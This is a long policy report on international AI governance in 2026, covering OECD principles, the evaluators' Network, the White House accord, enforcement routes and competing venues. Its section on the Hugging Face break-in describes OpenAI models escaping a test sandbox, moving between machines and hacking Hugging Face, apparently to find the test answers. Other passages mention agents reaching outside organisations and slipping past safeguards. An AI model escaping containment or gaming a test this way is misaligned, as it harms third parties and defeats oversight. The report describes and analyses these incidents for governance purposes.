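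The report may also have reached EU policy through Bengio. While leading the report's first edition, he chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice.

In Britain, Narayan's statement to Parliament included the institute's five-month figure. This shows that ministers consider the institute's tests good enough to quote, but not that they based any decision on them, because ministers also cite numbers to support what they already intended to do. In the United States, the institute had little part in the government's decisions to restrict or delay models.

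If a government published its reasons for a decision, readers could tell whether an institute's test had affected it. The government might announce, for example, that it had delayed a model because an institute's agents completed a larger share of hacking tasks than a limit set beforehand allowed. Such a notice is unlikely in the United States, where the process is classified.

### The White House accord

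On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

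The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company has promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
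| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. If the auditor spends January helping to write those standards, it will later be judging its own work, but if it doesn't help, the company alone decides what counts as the minimum. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

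The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. One might require outside experts to attack every model for a month before release, while another requires a week of tests by its own staff. Both could pass their audits, and a customer who learned only that they had passed wouldn't know how different their standards were.

Auditors have complained that nobody has set rules for them either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and a technology auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that firms that do the work properly could lose business to firms that don't. Both would benefit commercially from strict rules, which would shut out cheaper competitors. But they are right about the incentive, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one.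 Governments license financial auditors and prescribe accounting standards for this reason.

The Network's guidance could fill part of this gap. It is written for outside evaluators, it is free, and the US institute helped produce it. An auditor could use it to check whether a company's own benchmark tests were sound, for instance by asking for the full logs or for proof that someone had compared the AI grader with human graders. It would help less with an audit of controls, because it doesn't cover how to check whether staff follow the company's rules, such as who may approve a release.

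The accord's auditors can use the institutes' methods, but none of the accord's five published commitments requires those methods or mentions the guidance, NIST AI 800-2 or the US institute. As of November, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises, according to ABC News.

The US institute may still get a part through the officials in charge. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, are to run the task force's working group on the accord. Three of the institute's senior staff are to report to Cairncross and another White House official, Michael Kratsios, who attended the December meeting that set the deadlines. Reuters relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help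 manage the institute about six months before the planned move. Cairncross and Kratsios could easily ask its staff to recommend test methods or review the companies' standards, but no such request has been announced.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but didn't discuss any new laws or rules. If the task force wants the six companies' standards to be comparable, it could ask the companies to adopt a common testing method before the February deadline, though each should already have its own standards in place by then.

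## What happens when a company or government does not comply

Neither the OECD nor the Network can fine anyone, so a company or government that ignores their texts faces few direct consequences from them. Penalties come instead from the European Commission, American states and courts, under laws that apply whether or not the offender endorsed the OECD AI Principles.

### Four ways to break a norm

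Suppose a government that adheres to the Recommendation uses an AI system to cut people's benefits and gives them no way to challenge the result, contrary to principle 1.3. Other governments can object in the Digital Policy Committee, but that government also sits on the committee and helps approve its reports. The Recommendation has no procedure for suspending an Adherent or hearing a complaint about one. The people who lost their benefits would have to go to a national court, where their chances depend on whether their country has made the principle a legal right.

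A company that refuses an AI institute early access to a model breaks no law in most countries. The institute can still test the version that customers use, and it can tell the public about the refusal. But as Wählisch points out, the institute can't necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit to more tests. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a general-purpose model.

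A misleading Hiroshima report is riskier for the company. The OECD can only take the company off its list, but California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. General consumer law also covers deceptive claims. A prosecutor would still have to prove that a particular statement was false, and most companies' answers in 2025 were too vague for that.

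The fourth case is a member that stops taking part in the Network. No treaty binds the members, so an absent institute has no obligations to the others and does not have to explain its absence. The American institute seems to have faced no consequences for missing the third joint exercise. If a large institute left altogether, the remaining members would probably lose more than the departing institute, because they would have fewer skilled testers and a weaker claim to speak for the countries where developers are based.

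### Complaining to a National Contact Point

The OECD has something close to a complaints procedure, but it belongs to a different text, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct. These are recommendations from governments to companies on matters such as human rights, employment and consumer interests. Companies don't have to follow them, but governments that adhere to the Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and hears complaints. By the end of 2024 there were 52 of these offices, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*.

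A complaint goes through these stages:

1. **Filing.** Any interested party can complain, such as a community, a trade union or a campaign group, according to the British government's *Make a complaint about a multinational enterprise*. Complainants don't need a lawyer. If the complaint involves several contact points, they coordinate, as OECD Watch's *The OECD Guidelines and complaints* explains.
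2. **Initial assessment.** The contact point decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. It checks, for example, whether the complainant has a real interest in the matter and whether the evidence links the company to the alleged harm.
3. **Mediation.** The contact point offers to help the two sides reach an agreement. The company can refuse.
4. **Final statement.** The contact point publishes the outcome, usually with recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company followed the Guidelines.
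5. **Follow-up.** The contact point may check later whether the company did what it agreed to do.

In 2024 the contact points received 56 complaints and closed 52. The OECD reports that they had accepted 58% of the closed cases for further examination, and that 57% of cases with mediation ended in agreement. The mediation figure is based on only seven cases, four of which ended in agreement, and it excludes cases where the company refused to mediate. Including agreements reached in other ways, seven of about 30 accepted cases ended in agreement. In more than half of the cases where the parties failed to agree, the company had declined mediation.

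In four cases, contact points found that a company had not followed the Guidelines, but such a finding carries no fine. The process is also slow. Cases that ended in 2024 took an average of 1,053 days, or nearly three years, against a target of 12 to 14 months. About two-fifths of contact points had the equivalent of one full-time employee or less.

The procedure can still lead to an agreement. In April 2023 an international union federation complained to the Swiss contact point about Lombard Odier, a bank that had invested in a hotel operator accused of violating trade union rights. After mediation, the bank agreed in February 2024 to join a proposed joint effort by investors to press the operator. A similar complaint about AI could target a developer's investors, who may have more to lose from bad publicity than the developer.

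Many individual complainants do worse. In October 2025 a former manager in the Philippines complained to Australia's contact point about three Australian companies, alleging that they had used an improper employment structure and dismissed him for reporting it. The companies said he had failed his probation. In June 2026 the contact point decided not to examine the case further. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) gives two main reasons: he was pursuing the same dispute before many other bodies, and the complaint was broad and kept changing. The statement adds that the decision is not a finding on the merits, so neither side learned whether the companies had broken the Guidelines.

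FIDH's *Filing a complaint at the NCP*, a guide from an international human rights federation, criticises some contact points for dropping a case when the company refuses mediation, and some for rejecting complaints about future harm. Both problems would matter for AI. A complaint about an unreleased model would be mostly about future harm, which due diligence is supposed to prevent.

### How the Guidelines apply to AI

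The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence means that a company looks for harm its business could cause or contribute to, and acts on what it finds. The OECD wrote the guidance for companies that develop or use AI, to help them apply both the Guidelines and the AI Principles. In Principle 1.5, the OECD had already asked AI actors to adopt responsible business conduct, but gave little detail on what that involves.

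The OECD's general method for due diligence has six steps. A company builds responsible conduct into its management, identifies possible harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports publicly and helps to put right any harm it has caused. For example, a recruitment firm that buys software to sort job applications would ask the supplier how it had tested for discrimination, compare the software's rejections across groups of applicants, and publish what it had done. If it found that the software had wrongly rejected people, it would reconsider their applications.

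Nobody can file a complaint with a contact point under the AI Principles alone. A rejected applicant would have to allege a breach of the Guidelines, for instance of their human rights chapter, and could use the AI guidance to show what a careful company would have checked. There appears to be no public case yet about an AI model or product.

People have also begun using AI to write complaints under the procedure. In an annex to its statement, the Australian National Contact Point warns that changing one word of a request can make a chatbot turn a case against a company into an equally polished case for it. The examiner suggests that people confirm they have checked every word of the documents they submit.

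In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch criticizes the guidance for not identifying many human and environmental risks, but calls it a useful resource. The guidance's practical importance may depend on laws that make due diligence binding. The law firm Freshfields notes that an EU directive and national supply chain laws do this, including for certain AI-related risks. A company covered by these laws could use the OECD's method to help meet a duty that a regulator can enforce.

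### Where binding force lies

The European Commission can impose the largest fines. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Digital Omnibus did not postpone these powers, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

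The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules on models or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. This makes lying to the Commission much riskier than lying in a Hiroshima report. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Before ordering this, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A developer could offer, for example, to test its agents in the way the institutes recommend. This is one of the few direct ways for a voluntary testing method to become an enforceable duty.

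The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help expose problems that a developer's documents leave out.

American states set smaller fines. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer could easily afford one such fine, though repeated fines would add up and a public finding could hurt its business.

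Consumer law is older and covers far more companies. California's unfair competition law lets the state seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court may count a very large number of violations when a company has made the same claim to many customers. The state can also ask the court to order the company to change its behaviour. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general announced a suit accusing the company of deceptive practices and of hiding ChatGPT's risks. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

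### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and was running them in a "sandbox", an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. One internal service, however, could fetch software from outside. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

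They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find the answers to the test there. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days.

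If OpenAI staff had deliberately planned such an attack, they could have been prosecuted for hacking. Prosecution would be harder here because hacking offences usually require intent, and nobody seems to have told the models to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face also did not go to court. Zhang Ying (2026) writes in the Internet Law Review that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly pursue it, which left the matter to public authorities.

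| Body | What it could do | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Record the incident, discuss it and remove a company whose conduct contradicts its Hiroshima report | Published an article on agents that escape tests; no public sign of a removal |
| National Contact Point | Hear a complaint and offer mediation | Apparently nothing, for lack of a complaint |
| The Network | Share lessons and write guidance on testing agents | Planned work on agents, with no published guidance on containing them |
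| US institute | Ask OpenAI for information and advise developers | Published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation |
| European Commission | Demand information, order changes and impose fines | Requested information from OpenAI, according to Euronews |
| State attorneys general | Issue subpoenas and sue | Wrote to OpenAI, opened investigations and, in California, sued |
| California court | Order changes and penalties | Had not ruled |

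A complaint to a contact point would be a poor way to deal with an incident like this. One filed in August 2026 that took the average time would end in June 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the models. The contact point might also decline to examine it because of the Californian case, although parallel proceedings were only one of the reasons for the Australian decision.

SB 53 was written for frontier developers, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, developers must tell the state about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The exclusion is useful because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting it every time, but it makes little sense once the behaviour reaches another company's servers.

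The EU has a similar problem. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers argue this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. OpenAI said the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on the market and that the lawyers' argument is weaker for it. The Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and an escape during testing seems a clear example.

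The Commission can gather facts while this remains unsettled. In a separate case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Legal powers matter even when a company cooperates, because an institute that got too little information could only have asked again.

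American states acted at about the same time. In August, a coalition including Iowa and Alabama demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General said the break-in resulted from a badly managed security test. Alabama then issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is something that endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened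 its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The state's case rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The California Attorney General calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The court may reject these allegations, but they show how a prosecutor can use a company's voluntary safety promises against it without relying on any AI-specific law.

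### Are unenforceable norms empty?

There is fairly good evidence that companies drop voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. According to KQED, the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. If companies can change their own promises, they can presumably ignore OECD principles too.

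The usual reply is that such norms work indirectly, by giving customers, investors, insurers and courts a standard to apply. Effects on reputation are the hardest to measure. In August OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). No court had ordered this, but attorneys general had already written to the company that month, so fear of legal action may have mattered as much as reputation.

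Contracts are more reliable because they make a norm legally binding. A bank could refuse to buy an AI agent unless the developer agrees to follow named testing guidance, and could sue if the developer breaks that agreement. An insurer could charge more to a developer that ignores the guidance. The OECD likewise stresses the expectations of business partners and investors in a paper on why companies should engage with contact points. It is plausible that buyers and insurers would apply this pressure, but there is little public evidence yet that they base their terms on the Network's methods.

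Courts may eventually use these texts to decide what counts as reasonable care. In a negligence case, a judge or jury asks what a careful company would have done, and a published standard can help answer that without necessarily deciding the case. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. A developer could therefore follow common practice and still be held liable.

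The Network's July guidance would be of limited use to someone suing over the Hugging Face break-in, because it has little on agents and appeared in the same month as the attack. Future guidance on containing agents would be much better evidence, because a developer that ignored it could hardly claim it hadn't been warned.

Experience in banking offers some hope. Since 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has set standards for how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. The standards have no legal force, yet more than 100 countries adopted the first of them in some form. Even some of the committee's members have not fully complied. In 2014 its assessors rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU still kept some of its exceptions.

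Basel's success also depended on its members' authority over banks. The supervisors who agree on a standard can usually impose it in their own countries. In the Network, only the EU's AI Office has comparable power over developers.

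## Who is left out, and which other venues compete

A small group can write standards that many other countries adopt, as the Basel Committee did for banks. This is harder for AI because China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States, is in neither the OECD nor the Network. Most developing countries are also in neither. Governments have tried to bring more countries into both bodies, and they have also raised the same questions in other venues, including the UN and direct talks between the United States and China.

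### How many countries are outside

About 140 of the UN's 193 members have no place in either the OECD's AI work or the Network. Those that do include the OECD's 38 members, nine other countries that have adhered to its AI Recommendation, and Kenya, which belongs only to the Network. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus take part only through the EU, and India, Senegal and Serbia only through the Global Partnership on AI, which combined its work with the OECD's in 2024. Only three of Africa's 54 UN members have a place: Egypt as an Adherent, Kenya in the Network and Senegal through the partnership.

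Even fewer can change the OECD's text. Egypt can promise to follow the Recommendation, but only the 38 members vote in the Council.

The Network's members can partly make up for the absence of other countries. Its second joint exercise covered Telugu and Cantonese, although neither India nor China has an institute in the Network. But translating a prompt is easier than knowing which harms matter locally. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, the internet policy specialist Komaitis (2026) gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices a risk in a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

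Outsiders also have less reason to accept the results. A government that did not help write a testing method can dismiss it as serving someone else's interests, and the US institute makes this easier by saying it takes part to promote American values.

China took part at first, signing the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement about severe AI risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda among the signatories, but not China. The US institute has since tested several Chinese models with methods that China had no say in, though China can read the published methods.

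China has also been gathering partners. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). The number of partners is little indication of what they agreed to do, but developing countries that want a say in AI rules now have another venue.

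### Attempts to widen the circle

| Route | Who has used it | What a country gains | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the OECD | Eight countries in talks, including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand | A vote in the Council | Nothing, but the talks take years |
| Adhere to the Recommendation | Nine non-members, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia | A public commitment and a place in the OECD's tracking | A vote on the text |
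| Join the Global Partnership on AI | India, Senegal and Serbia, among others | A part in joint projects | A vote on the text |
| Join the Network | Kenya | A part in joint tests and guidance | Money and staff for testing |

The Global Partnership on AI has done the most to bring in large developing countries. Canada and France led its creation in 2020, and its 15 founding members included India. It ran expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, while the OECD, which hosted its secretariat, ran its own on similar subjects. At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, the members agreed to combine their work with the OECD's under the partnership's name, with 44 countries taking part.

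The merger changed little for most of the 44, because they were already in the OECD or had adhered to the Recommendation. The exceptions were India, Senegal and Serbia, which could now work on AI with all the OECD's members on equal terms but still can't vote on the Recommendation. Countries outside the OECD also lost a separate venue that one of them could lead, as India did in 2024. The loss was modest because OECD staff had supported the partnership from the start.

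Kenya is the only African member of the Network, and its institute has no known budget of its own. Nigeria and Rwanda signed the same ministerial statement in Seoul as Kenya but aren't members. One country can't represent a continent, and a member that can't afford to run many tests will mostly comment on other members' work.

### Where India stands

India takes part in the OECD's AI work through the Global Partnership, but it is not in the Network. It is not an OECD member, and it was not among the Recommendation's Adherents in December 2023. In 2019, however, it accepted the principles drawn from the OECD's as a member of the G20.

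India's signature in Seoul did not make it a member of the Network. The Network grew out of a separate statement by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. India did not sign that statement and is not on the British institute's list of ten members. The Indian government announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, so the lack of a suitable body does not explain its absence.

India has been most active in the broadest venue. It hosted the February 2026 summit, whose declaration more than eighty states and organisations endorsed, but did not sign the Paris declaration of November 2026, whose signatories agreed to do more. These two decisions are weak evidence that the government wants influence without commitments on frontier models.

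### What the other venues can do

| Venue | Who takes part | What it can do that the OECD and the Network can't | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; every UN member in the dialogue | Give all governments the same evidence and a hearing | No access to unreleased models |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Bind every UN member | The US, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto |
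| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Get promises from governments and developers, including Chinese ones | Nobody has the permanent job of checking them |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Let a few leaders start a project within months | No China, India or developing country |
| G20 | Large economies, including the US, China and India | Put those three countries' leaders at one table | Needs consensus among rivals |
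| US-China talks | Two governments | Bring together the governments that could restrain most leading developers | Nobody else has a say |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to civilian AI. The panel reviews existing research each year without recommending particular policies. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

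The UN's scientific panel on AI partly repeats the work of the International AI Safety Report, for which Britain's institute provides the secretariat. The panel's advantage is that the General Assembly appointed it, so a minister in Ghana or Bolivia can't object that rich countries picked the scientists. That may persuade more governments to read the evidence, but it won't produce new evidence about unreleased models.

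The summits have reached at least one company that the OECD's reporting can't: China's Zhipu AI, one of 16 developers that signed safety commitments in Seoul. The US institute has since assessed models from the company, which is now called Z.ai. A weakness of the summits is that each host chooses a new theme. Bletchley dealt with severe risks, while the Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on investment and access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement.

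The G20 could become more important. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain also coordinates the Network, so it could offer G20 members the Network's methods. But the G20 adopted its 2019 principles quickly because they required so little, and an agreement on testing frontier models would require more.

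### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and called the meeting successful (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described an exchange at these talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

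Placing AI in the trade talks gives it to the same officials who negotiate tariffs, so either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety to get a better deal on something else. Officials who handle AI incidents would have less reason to do that, but they would also have less access to the two presidents.

Xi then visited Washington, and the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. Apart from the American term "Super Intelligence", the main difference is that the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and China promised it "in" November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

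The incident channel could be the most useful part of the U.S.-China AI talks. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and got into an American hospital's network, a quick message from Beijing could help the hospital stop the agent and persuade Washington that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. For that to work, both sides need to know which incidents to report, how fast and to whom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

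Before the next presidential meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Network does similar work. The US institute could share with China the practices it has already agreed on with its partners, or American officials could develop separate ones with China that the other nine members never see.

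Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he refers to "any military decisions" at one point and only to "major" operations at another. The difference matters because a rule about major operations might still allow a single drone to select its own target. It is unclear whether the wider dialogue held its November round.

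### The September call

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It was partly a response to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests and breaking into real systems. It makes three demands:

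1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

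The demand for mandatory testing is odd because the leaders address it to companies. A company that promises to test every model can change its mind unless a law requires the testing. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore all signed, although none of their institutes can compel developers to act. To make testing mandatory, these governments could start by passing laws at home.

Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission supported the call at launch. The countries extended well beyond Europe and included Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, according to Komaitis. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc points out.

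### The Paris declaration

Three of those absentees signed a different text seven weeks later. On 9 November President Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration.

The signatories made three commitments:

- **Evaluation.** They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format, and create a public repository.
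- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose known risks, support independent evaluation and be able to shut down models. Governments recognise that their laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.
- **Warning.** They will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Under its first commitment, the declaration recognises the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. This gives the Network political support but no money or new powers. The task is also hard, since the members had left open the format of test reports, among other questions.

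The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) officially lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press counts differ. For example, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

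The Network's members split over the two texts:

| Network member | September call, at launch | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| South Korea, United States | No | No |

The ten governments that agreed in July on how to run a benchmark did not, as a group, back either statement about what should follow from the results, though some may have joined the September call since.

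The Paris text is better than the OECD's on shutdown. The OECD's clause on override mechanisms doesn't specify who must provide them. In Paris, developers promised to implement mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This clearly covers an agent that gets loose during a company's own test, and makes the developer responsible for stopping it. The promise still has no time limit, and a model that people have already downloaded is outside the developer's control.

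Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company could arguably keep the promise by carrying on as before. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but in most countries the authorities have set none for frontier models.

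CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports, and the criticism is fair. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so if two signatories tested a model and found that it could guide a novice through most steps of making a biological weapon, the declaration would not oblige the model's developer to stop. It also has no deadlines, penalties or inspectors. But a specific public promise can cause trouble for a company that breaks it. OpenAI signed one week before California sued it, partly over earlier assurances about safety.

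### Keep the group small

There are four competing views on where this work should be done. The governments that founded the Network acted on the first, that a few capable states should do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument about AI policy in general in a 2024 essay, proposing that a coalition of democracies keep a lead in powerful AI and then share the benefits with countries that join it.

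For testing, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluating a frontier model takes scarce skills and access to the model.
2. Only a few states have both.
3. Each new member makes agreement slower and leaks more likely.
4. Other countries can use the methods once the group has published them.
5. So a small group should write the methods.

The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The Network did produce usable guidance within two years, which would be quick for a UN body. The second premise is doubtful, because if skill were the test for membership, China would have a better claim than Kenya, and probably than several other members. The Network's members are states that trust one another. That is a reasonable basis for sharing secrets about dangerous models, but it does little to support a claim to speak for the world.

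### Move the work to the UN

China's government has argued since 2023 that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, haven't gone that far, but they too call for a more inclusive global dialogue. They describe AI as a common challenge, not a race between a handful of countries or companies.

The argument for setting international AI rules at the UN is that people who bear a risk should have some say, at least through their governments, in how much of it others may create. A cyberattack by an AI agent can hit a bank in Lagos as easily as one in London, and only the UN gives every government a seat.

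I accept the first two steps, but a seat in the UN doesn't give a country the ability to test a model. The UN has no evaluation teams comparable to Britain's, and its panel has to rely on what others have found. A text that 193 governments accept would probably also be vaguer than one that suits 38, and the OECD's is already vague. The UN seems better suited to hearing which risks worry people. The Elders, for instance, list environmental damage, mass surveillance and the premature use of commercial AI in weapons, none of which the Network's guidance covers. Another part of the UN would have to handle weapons, since the new panel and dialogue exclude military uses.

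### Link many expert bodies

Komaitis accepts most of the September call but doubts the need for a new institution. He wants neither a small club nor a single global authority. His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, others allocate addresses in each region, and another coordinates domain names.

Komaitis's best example comes from internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was chaotic. A response centre was then set up, but separate teams formed in different countries and industries rather than the centre becoming a world authority. In 1990 the teams created a forum for sharing what they learned. Komaitis concludes that when a system is too complex to govern from one centre, it is better to build skills close to the problems and then connect them. For AI, that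 would mean more national or regional institutes, with common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models.

This would help with a problem the other views tend to overlook, which is that governments depend on companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. It would also suit countries that don't need a full frontier testing laboratory but want to know how a model behaves in their own schools or courts.

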